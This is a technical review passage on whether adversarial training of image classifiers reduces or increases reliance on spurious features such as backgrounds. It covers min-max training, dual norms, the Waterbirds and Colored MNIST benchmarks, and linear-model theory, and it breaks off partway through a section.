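# Does adversarial training on spurious features make a model ignore shortcuts or rely on them more?

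## Spurious features, adversarial training and how reliance is measured

Suppose an image classifier learns to tell landbirds from waterbirds using photographs in which most landbirds stand on land and most waterbirds are near water. A classifier that uses only the background can score well on these photographs, but it will fail on a landbird in front of a lake. The bird's shape and plumage are a *core feature*, meaning that their relation to the label stays the same when the data change. The background is a *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, because it predicts the label in the training data but may not do so in new data.

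Adversarial training fits a model to inputs with small changes computed to hurt its performance most. Researchers developed it to defend against deliberate manipulation, and they disagree about its effect on shortcuts. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that it can help a model ignore backgrounds, at least when all examples from one source share a perturbation. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that it increases reliance on spurious features, both in a linear model and in many image classifiers. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) argue that the outcome depends on the data, particularly on how strong the spurious correlation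 is and how easily each feature separates the classes.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation between the label and an input feature spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. In a bird photo, the background is a shortcut if the task is to name the bird, but if the task is to name the habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird is the shortcut. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collect data. If one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature would predict the label. Moayeri and colleagues use a statistical version of the definition, in which the label is independent of the spurious features once the core features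 are known, so a model that used the bird's features perfectly would gain nothing from the background.

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does not enforce this. It looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data as small as possible:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and L measures how wrong the prediction is. The objective allows the model to use any predictive feature. According to the survey, models tend to pick up a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features.

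### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed adversarial training as a min-max problem. For a finite training set it reads:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The inner maximisation searches, for each example, for the perturbation δᵢ within the budget ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation fits the parameters to the perturbed inputs, with each label yᵢ unchanged. This assumes that no perturbation within the budget turns a landbird into a waterbird.

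For a deep network the inner problem is too hard to solve exactly at every training step, so practitioners approximate it with gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves each coordinate by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.25, a single step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

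Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though isolated perturbations that do far more damage could still exist.

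### Budgets and dual norms

The size of a perturbation can be measured with different norms. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as the typical choices.

In practice, the norms differ in whether coordinates share the budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the adversary can move every pixel by 0.1 at once. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.1, moving one pixel by 0.1 uses the whole budget. The ℓ2 norm lies in between. The same ε therefore allows very different perturbations under different norms, and Wang and colleagues multiply the ℓ2 budget by √d, where d is the number of coordinates, before comparing ℓ2 with ℓ∞. For an input with 10,000 coordinates, that factor is 100.

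The *scale* of a feature is how far its value moves between classes, measured in the same units as the budget. A budget of ε = 0.1 barely changes a feature that goes from −1 in one class to 1 in the other, but it can reverse a feature that goes from −0.05 to 0.05. Scale differs from *separability*, which is the distance between the class means relative to the spread around them. Multiplying a feature by ten makes its scale ten times larger but leaves its separability unchanged.

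For a linear score, w·x, the inner problem has an exact solution. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and the largest possible change is ε times the *dual norm* of the weights. The dual norm of w is simply the largest value that |w·δ| can reach when δ has size 1. As Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues set out in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), the ℓ1 norm is dual to the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm is dual to itself. Take a model with two weights, w = (3, −4), and a budget of ε = 0.1:

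| Budget | Perturbation that raises the score most | Change in score | Dual norm of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5 | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.1) | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | ℓ∞: 4 |

The adversary can lower the score by the same amount by flipping the signs of the perturbation. Under ℓ∞, it changes both coordinates by the maximum allowed. Under ℓ2, it changes each coordinate in proportion to its weight, and under ℓ1, it changes only the coordinate with the larger weight.

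In a linear model, a term that depends on the size of the weights can replace the adversary in the objective. With labels y = ±1 and an ℓ∞ budget ε, the logistic loss on one example becomes ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)). With squared error and a general norm, the loss becomes (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)², where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm. Moayeri and colleagues start from this squared-error form in their theorem on adversarial linear regression.

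The weight term resembles older methods that shrink weights. Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training gives solutions very close to those of the Lasso, a regression method that penalises the ℓ1 norm and sets many weights to exactly zero. Solutions from ℓ2 adversarial training resemble those of ridge regression, which penalises the squared ℓ2 norm and shrinks weights without removing them. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that, in logistic regression, the adversarial term sits inside the loss. Its effect can therefore fade once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, unlike the effect of an ordinary weight penalty.

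In a deep network the rule holds only approximately, for small ε. Xin and colleagues linearise the objective and get the standard loss plus ε times the average norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. In both the linear and deep cases, the extra term does not identify which inputs are core and which are spurious, so any preference for the bird over the background has to come from how the term interacts with the data.

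### Two similar names

Some methods for removing shortcuts are also called "adversarial" but work differently. They train a second network to predict the spurious attribute, such as the background, from the main model's internal features, while the main model learns features that prevent this prediction. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), which *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares with other algorithms, work this way, with the source of each example as the attribute. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, these methods do not perturb the inputs, and they need the attribute labeled in advance.

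Adversarial training is also easy to confuse with its goal, robustness to attack at test time. Wang and colleagues call this *adversarial robustness* and distinguish it from *distribution robustness*, which is how well a model performs after the data shift. Mądry and colleagues' best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, under the strongest attacks they tried. These results measure adversarial robustness, not how much the networks depend on backgrounds.

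### Correlation shift and diversity shift

In a *correlation shift*, the spurious feature takes the same values in the test data as in training, but its relation to the label changes, as when waterbirds start to appear on land. In a *diversity shift*, the test data contain values or styles that were absent from training, as when a model trained on cartoons is tested on sketches.

Ye and colleagues give both a formula. Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution, and z a value of some feature that does not determine the label. Then:

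diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values z that occur in only one of the two distributions

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values z that occur in both, with the sum running over the labels y

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps values that are rare in either distribution from counting for much.

For example, suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of each appear on the matching background in training but only 50% do at test. A bird on a water background then has a 95% chance of being a waterbird in training and a 50% chance at test, so the correlation shift is 0.45. If only 5% matched at test, it would be 0.9. The diversity shift is zero in both cases because no new backgrounds appear at test.

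Success on one kind of shift is weak evidence of success on the other. Ye and colleagues found that most algorithms designed to handle shifted data beat standard training on at most one of the two. The dispute over shortcuts is mainly about correlation shift, so it can't be settled by results on sketches or on images from a new hospital, which test the other kind.

### Measuring reliance

*Reliance* is how much a model's predictions depend on a given feature. *Invariance* to a feature means the predictions do not change when the feature changes.

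The weights of a linear model give a direct measure of its reliance on spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues divide the sum of squared weights on the spurious features by the sum of squared weights on all features. If the weight of −4 in the example above belongs to the spurious feature, the share is 16/25, or 0.64. But the share depends on the features' units. Multiplying the spurious feature by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the share to below 0.02. The measure is therefore safest for comparing models that use the same features on the same scale.

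A deep network has no single weight for the background, so researchers measure its reliance on the background by breaking the correlation between background and label and seeing how much accuracy the network loses. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water or land scenes. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, and 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds.

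The usual measure on Waterbirds is the gap in accuracy between the majority groups, where bird and background match, and the minority groups, where they do not. A model that used only the background would score 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. Sagawa and colleagues report a related measure, accuracy on the worst of the four groups. Their standard model reached 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the skewed training data, and 60.0% on the worst group. This weakness did not show in its training accuracy, because the model classified every training image correctly, including the mismatched birds.

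*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a more extreme test, Colored MNIST, in which a model has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured each image red or green. They split the training data into two *domains*, subsets that each have their own link between shortcut and label. The colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images in one domain, 10% in the other, and 90% at test. A model that uses only the digit can reach 75% accuracy everywhere, while one that uses only the colour gets about 85% in training and 10% at test. Standard training produced a model close to the colour-only one, with 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. Colour is the better predictor in training because the dataset was built that way, which may not be true of backgrounds in ordinary photographs.

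In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made ImageNet-9 by grouping part of the ImageNet photo collection into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They then moved the objects onto new backgrounds, taken from an image of the same class in the Mixed-Same version and from an image of a random class in Mixed-Rand.

The *background gap* is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions contain pasted objects, so traces of the editing should affect both about equally. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes the comparison stricter by pairing images that have the same object at the same position and size. Xiao and colleagues measured gaps of 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for models trained only on images from the nine classes. Training data alone can change the gap considerably, so a fair test of adversarial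 training has to hold the data fixed.

Adversarially trained models usually have lower accuracy on ordinary images, which also complicates the measurement. Falls from 90% to 80% and from 50% to 40% are both ten-point gaps, but the first model loses 11% of its correct answers and the second loses 20%. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also report the background gap as a percentage of the accuracy on Mixed-Same.

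## The case that adversarial training removes unreliable features

A change too small for a person to notice can turn an image classifier's correct prediction into a confident mistake, even when the shape and plumage of the bird in the image still look the same. On the optimistic view, the classifier must therefore have used some other cue, one that predicts the label in the training data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training penalises such cues, so the model should rely on more dependable ones, which should also keep working when the data changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* that adversarial training lets networks predict from "intrinsic features rather than spurious features".

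### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a small mathematical model in which this happens. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature usually equals the label, and d others are only faintly related to it:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

xᵢ ~ N(ηy, 1) for i = 2, …, d + 1

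The second line means each weak feature is ηy plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 4/√d = 0.04, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.04y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign is wrong only if the noise exceeds four standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it gives the right label 99.997% of the time.

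Standard training therefore favours the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with weights of total length 1 and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x). The strong feature is wrong on 5% of examples, and a classifier that gives it more weight than the pooled weak features does so badly on those examples that its average loss is above 0.0008. A classifier that ignores the strong feature has an average loss below 0.0004. The trained classifier relies on the weak features and is more than 99% accurate.

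Suppose an ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.08. Subtracting 0.08y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.04y to −0.04y, so the weak features look like those of the opposite class. The standard classifier's accuracy falls below 1%. The attack cannot change the strong feature's sign, because that would require moving it by more than 1.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, as the dual-norm rule implies, the adversary lowers the margin y w·x by ε‖w‖₁. Each feature therefore has to earn back what its weight costs. If the weight has the right sign, the feature's average contribution to the margin is:

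|wᵢ| · ( |E[y xᵢ]| − ε )

For a weak feature, the bracket is 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04, so any weight on it increases the adversarial loss. For x₁, the bracket is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. Adversarial training therefore sets the weights on all the weak features to zero and keeps x₁, which gives 95% accuracy both with and without the attack.

The loss of accuracy on clean data is unavoidable here, whatever the classifier. To see why, count how often a classifier predicts against the weak features, meaning against the class whose distribution they follow. Let A be the rate at which it does so when x₁ agrees with them, and B the rate when x₁ disagrees. On clean data the weak features follow the true class, so every prediction against them is an error:

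standard error = pA + (1 − p)B

After the attack they follow the wrong class, so only predictions against them are correct. The strong feature now disagrees with them whenever it is right, which has probability p:

robust accuracy = pB + (1 − p)A

Since p is at least ½, the second quantity is at most p/(1 − p) times the first. A classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore satisfies:

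robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they come from the data distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s, with ε = 0.2. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98% to 94% and raised accuracy under attack from 14% to 76%. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier, which suggests that much of the benefit of adversarial training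 comes from the choice of features.

### Robust and non-robust features in images

An overlapping team extended the idea to deep networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

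E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *useful, non-robust* feature correlates with the label on clean data, but an adversary can destroy or reverse the correlation. In the model above, x₁ is robustly useful and the weak features are non-robust.

Nobody can list the features of a photograph in this way, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. In one experiment, they took an adversarially trained network and recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer for each training image. They then started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations. The resulting image kept the features the adversarially trained network used, while everything else came from the random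 image and had no relation to the label. Standard training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy on the original test set, with and without an attack. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's activations, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

Another experiment isolated the non-robust features. It perturbed each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a target class, then labelled the image as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on this set in the standard way and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

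| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The bottom row is the strongest evidence because the visible features there consistently pointed to the wrong class. A network that had learned to call dog shapes "cat" would fail on every dog in the test set. The network in that row reached 43.7% because it learned from perturbations people can hardly see.

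These experiments are strong evidence that ordinary networks rely heavily on fragile features, but weaker evidence that those features are shortcuts. The perturbed cues predicted labels on unmodified test images, so they are real regularities in the data, and neither experiment tested whether they would fail in a different domain. Ilyas and colleagues describe the features as brittle under a human choice of what counts as a small change, which is different from being unstable across datasets.

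### Causal accounts of adversarial vulnerability

Two papers explicitly link adversarial vulnerability to spurious correlations by analyzing what causes an image to look as it does. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, divide the causes into the label, factors that someone could manipulate, and factors that nobody can. For a handwritten digit, these might be the digit itself, its position on the page, and the writer's style. They treat an adversarial attack as a special type of manipulation that changes the image but not the label's influence on it. On this account, networks are vulnerable because they fit factors that have no bearing on the label.

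Zhang, Zhang and Li accept this diagnosis but do not recommend adversarial training to fix it. They argue that it protects a model against the manipulations seen in training but leaves it vulnerable to others. In their tests on MNIST, training a network on digits shifted in one direction made it worse at recognising digits shifted in the other. They instead propose a generative model that represents the manipulation separately and can adapt to a new one at test time.

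Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, stay closer to adversarial training. In their causal graph, *content* C determines the label Y, while *style* S covers every other cause of the image X. Content and style are independent, but they become linked once the image is known. For example, a dark patch on a bird could come from its plumage or from a shadow, so learning that there was no shadow tells you something about the plumage. A network can exploit this link, and the prediction splits accordingly:

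P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s)

An attack could change either the style itself or the association between style and label. Zhang, Gong and colleagues argue that an imperceptible perturbation hardly changes the style, so attacks must work through the association. They conclude that networks are vulnerable because they focus too much on spurious correlations between style and label.

Their method makes the predictions on clean and attacked images match and adds a term for the association between style and label. Adversarial training, the ordinary min-max problem, is the special case in which this term and the clean-data term have zero weight, so it does not treat style explicitly. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the style term raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 46.4% to 51.8% at the end of training.

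That gain is in robustness to attacks, and the paper does not test changes in background or style. In its graph, style is independent of content and only content determines the label, so style alone carries no information about the label, whereas a water background in Waterbirds carries a great deal. The causal argument therefore covers cues that are informative only in combination with the rest of the image, and applies to ordinary shortcuts only by analogy.

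### From perturbed examples to shifted datasets

A more direct way to handle distribution shift is *distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains a model to do well on the worst distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the training data. The distance used here is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. If it is measured in pixel values, a slightly blurred copy of a dataset is close to the original and a set of cartoons is far away.

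Searching over all distributions sounds impossible, but Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a duality result that reduces it to perturbing one example at a time:

worst loss within distance ρ = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + average of φ(x, y) }

φ(x, y) = max over x′ of { L(θ, x′, y) − γ · c(x′, x) }

Here c(x′, x) measures how far x moves to reach x′, and γ is the penalty per unit of c. Changing a label carries an infinite penalty, so only the inputs move. This is adversarial training with a penalty on distance instead of a hard limit. With a hard limit of ε on how far each example may move, the worst distribution is the one in which every example gets its own worst perturbation. A model with low adversarial loss therefore has low loss on every distribution within that limit, including ones that nobody constructed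 as an attack.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, extend the guarantee from the training sample to new data. They prove that if a model's loss changes little when its training inputs move by up to 2r, its loss on any distribution within r of the true one will be close to its training loss, given enough examples. The error term, however, contains (2d)^(2D/r² + 1)/n, where d is the number of input values, D is the diameter of the data and n is the sample size. With r = 8/255 and a diameter of only 100, the exponent is above 200,000. The theorem supports the argument qualitatively, but no real image dataset is large enough for it to give a useful bound.

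A more serious problem is that changing a shortcut can require a much larger perturbation than adversarial training allows. Suppose that swapping a land background for water changes 80% of the values in a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.3 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each change is about ten times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance between the original and swapped images is about 104, while the adversarially trained ImageNet models that Moayeri and colleagues examined had ℓ2 budgets of at most 5.

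A limit on the average distance moved allows a few images to move far if the rest stay put, but this helps very little. If the share of matching backgrounds falls from 95% to 50%, 45% of the images have to cross from one background to the other, which puts the two distributions about 70 apart by the same root-mean-square measure. A ball of radius 5 allows only 0.2% of the images to cross, enough to cover a fall from 95% to about 94.8%.

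Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds guarantee nothing for distant distributions such as ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons and other renditions in which most pixels differ from those of photographs. They tested their image models on noise, blur and similar corruptions, and found that adversarial training helped. These corruptions damage both the bird and the background and leave the correlation between them intact.

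In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) try to cover larger image changes by measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer instead of in pixels. Adding colour to a greyscale digit changes many pixels but may leave its learned representation almost unchanged, so the coloured digit can fall within the allowed distance. Their method repeatedly generates worst-case examples under this distance and adds them to the training set. It improved performance on unfamiliar digit datasets and on street scenes in other seasons and weather.

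For a shortcut, though, the learned distance is circular because it depends on the features the network already uses. A network that relies on the background must represent it in that layer, so an image with a swapped background is likely to be far from the original there. The method works best for changes that are already small in that layer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues compared standard training with ordinary adversarial training on four datasets with shifted test data. With adversarial training, average accuracy rose only from 71.1% to 71.2%, and on NICO, a dataset of objects photographed in varied contexts, it fell from 70.7% to 68.2%. They attribute the weak results to real shifts usually being much larger than the perturbations used in training.

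### Hard to perturb or stable across domains

The main objection to the optimistic view is that it conflates two meanings of "robust". The word can mean that an adversary can't easily change a feature within the perturbation budget, or that the feature's relation to the label stays the same in new data. Neither property implies the other; for example, a background that fills most of the picture is very hard to perturb but can still be a shortcut.

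In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training can make a classifier rely entirely on a spurious feature. The equations don't require x₁ to be a core feature, and x₁ agrees with the label 95% of the time, the same rate at which backgrounds match in Waterbirds. If x₁ is the background and the weak features are thousands of faint plumage details, adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the background. Its accuracy drops to 50% if backgrounds match half the time at test, and to 5% if they match 5% of the time. The standard classifier, which uses the plumage, stays above 99% in both cases.

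Ilyas and colleagues' own theory points the same way. They study two Gaussian classes under ℓ2 adversarial training and find that the learned means stay correct while the learned variances grow. For a single independent feature with variance s, the learned variance is:

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. Compare a large feature, with class means at ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, with a small one, at ±0.1 and 0.1. They separate the classes equally well. The classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its learned variance, so under standard training both contribute 1 to the average score. With λ = 10, the large feature contributes 0.84 and the small one 0.07. The formula contains the scale of the features and their spread, but nothing about whether they will still predict the label tomorrow.

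Moayeri and colleagues tested the objection by adding a shortcut to CIFAR-10. They tinted each image by raising every value in one colour channel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most images from the first five classes became redder and most from the other five became greener, while a minority received the opposite tint. The ratio of majority to minority ranged from 1:1, where the tint is unrelated to the class, to 19:1, where 95% of images have the usual tint for their class. They used standard training to fit a ResNet-18, a common image network, to each version, then attacked the resulting models on test images with the same link between tint and class.

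Accuracy under attack rose as the link between the spurious feature and the label got stronger. It should have fallen if reliance on spurious features were what makes networks vulnerable. Going from the weakest link to the strongest raised accuracy up to four times as much under attack as on clean images. A likely reason is that the adversary cannot remove a tint of 0.25, which is eight times a typical ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Making images brighter or darker, by multiplying their pixel values by 1.25 or 0.75, gave the same pattern.

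A colour tint is artificial, so Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with the backgrounds of ImageNet-9. They took pretrained networks, most of them adversarially trained, and fine-tuned one copy of each on Mixed-Same, where the background fits the class, and another on Mixed-Rand, where it is random. They tested each copy on the kind of images it had been tuned on, and their attacks used the norm and budget from the network's original training. Every network did better with informative backgrounds, and in nearly all cases the advantage was larger under attack than on clean images.

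Some spurious correlations make a network harder to attack, which refutes the causal accounts in their general form. A narrower version could still be true. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their spurious features may differ from those in the causal accounts, and the tint does differ from style in the *CausalAdv* graph because the tint predicts the class on its own. The mislabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that small, faint cues may still cause much of the vulnerability.

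The experiment also does not show that adversarial training creates reliance on shortcuts. The CIFAR-10 networks had only standard training, and the tint had the same relationship to the labels at test time, so the experiment did not measure how much worse the networks would do without it. It does show why an adversarial objective could reward such reliance, because a large shortcut helps most when the network is under attack. For linear regression, Moayeri and colleagues derive conditions under which adversarial training moves weight onto spurious features that standard training would ignore.

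## The case that adversarial training increases reliance on shortcuts

The main theoretical argument that adversarial training can create reliance on shortcuts comes from a linear regression model that Moayeri and colleagues analysed. In their model, standard training with unlimited data gives the spurious features no weight, so any weight they receive under adversarial training is due to the adversarial perturbations.

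Each input x is a list of m numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution, mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of features varies together. Some of the features are core and the rest are spurious. The label is also a number:

y = β·x + u

The noise u is Gaussian and independent of x. The true weights β are zero on every spurious feature, but these features still correlate with the label because they correlate with the core features. For example, y could be a score for how well a bird is adapted to water, the core features could be measurements of its feet and bill, and a spurious feature could be the amount of blue in the background.

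The best weights w for standard training with squared error are the true weights β, as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others.

### From the inner maximum to a closed form

The model's error on a clean input is r = y − w·x. The most damaging perturbation of size ε shifts the prediction by ε‖w‖\* in the direction that increases this error, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. The squared error therefore rises from r² to (|r| + ε‖w‖\*)², the form given in the first section.

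Expanding the square and averaging over the data gives three terms:

E[r²] + 2ε‖w‖\* · E|r| + ε²‖w‖\*²

The error r equals (β − w)·x + u, a sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian with mean zero. Its variance is:

s² = (w − β)ᵀ Σ (w − β) + variance of u

For a Gaussian variable with standard deviation s, the average square is s² and the average absolute value is c·s, with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Substituting these values gives Theorem 1 of Moayeri and colleagues:

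adversarial loss = s² + 2cεs‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*² = (1 − c²)s² + (cs + ε‖w‖\*)²

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) derived this formula for ℓ2 budgets and uncorrelated features in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. The newer version covers any covariance and any ℓp norm. It also shows that the loss is convex in w, so every local minimum is a global one. If the solution puts weight on a spurious feature, the cause is therefore the objective rather than a failure of the optimiser.

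The loss depends on the weights only through s, the typical error on clean inputs, and ‖w‖\*, which determines how far the adversary can shift the prediction. Clean error is at its minimum at w = β, so shrinking the weights slightly barely raises it but lowers ‖w‖\* in proportion. With noisy labels, some shrinking therefore lowers the loss even when the adversary's budget is tiny. But smaller core weights leave part of the label unpredicted, and a correlated spurious feature can then predict some of it.

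What this costs depends on the norm. Suppose a spurious feature that had no weight receives a small weight t:

- Under an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm grows by only about t²/(2‖w‖₂), which is negligible when t is small.
- Under an ℓ1 budget, the dual norm is the largest single weight, so t costs nothing until it exceeds the largest weight already in use.
- Under an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, so it grows by the full amount t.

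Theorem 1 only rewrites the loss, so it does not by itself prove that spurious weights appear. It does explain why these weights incur little penalty under ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets and a larger one under ℓ∞.

### Making the adversary spread its budget

Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect as a game between the model and an adversary. If the model uses only the core features, the adversary can use its whole perturbation budget on them. The spurious features are worse predictors, but they are unperturbed, so with a large enough budget the model does better by using them too. If the model used only the spurious features, the core features would be both unperturbed and more informative, so at equilibrium the model uses both kinds.

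A small example, not taken from the paper, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the spurious feature is an exact copy of a single core feature. Weights of (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) on the core and spurious features then give identical predictions on clean data. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the adversary can change the prediction by at most ε with the first weights and 0.71ε with the second. Under an ℓ1 budget, the maximum for the second weights is 0.5ε, compared with ε for the first, because the changes to the two features can total at most ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the maximum is ε for both, because the adversary can change each feature by the full ε at once.

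Now suppose the copy is three times as large as the core feature. The weights (0, 1/3) give the same predictions as before, but they reduce the ℓ∞ damage to ε/3. For copies of three sizes, the table shows the safest weights that keep the clean predictions unchanged.

| Size of the copy | ℓ1 budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the core feature | (0.75, 0.75), damage 0.75ε | (0.9, 0.3), damage 0.95ε | (1, 0), damage ε |
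| Same size | (0.5, 0.5), damage 0.5ε | (0.5, 0.5), damage 0.71ε | any split, damage ε |
| Three times the core feature | (0.25, 0.25), damage 0.25ε | (0.1, 0.3), damage 0.32ε | (0, 0.33), damage 0.33ε |

Under ℓ1, the copy gets half of the squared weight, whatever its size. Under ℓ2, its share rises from 10% to 50% to 90% as the copy gets larger. Under ℓ∞, one feature gets all the weight unless the two are the same size.

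Spreading weight across features was proposed as a defence before adversarial training of deep networks. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, argued that a classifier should not give too much weight to any single feature, because features can change their distribution or disappear when a sensor fails. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, argued that the best way to spread weight depends on the attacker's norm. An ℓ1 attacker calls for a penalty on the largest weight, which makes the weights more even, while an ℓ∞ attacker calls for a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero.

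Demontis and colleagues tested this on a spam filter that used 200 words and a malicious PDF detector that used 114 keyword counts. The attacker tried to change as few words or keywords as possible, which corresponds to an ℓ1 budget. Of the five penalties they compared, the penalty on the largest weight best slowed the classifier's loss of performance as the number of changes grew. This supports the mechanism as an explanation of robustness to attack, but the experiments did not separate core features from spurious ones.

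Globerson and Roweis recommended spreading weight across features because features can change at test time. This helps when all features are equally likely to fail. But if the core features are stable and a model already relies on them alone, giving weight to the background only adds a possible source of error.

### When the spurious feature is an imperfect copy

When a shortcut is an exact copy of the core feature, the two are equally predictive on clean data. Real shortcuts are less reliable, so using them lowers accuracy somewhat, and the adversarial objective trades off that drop in accuracy against the gain in robustness.

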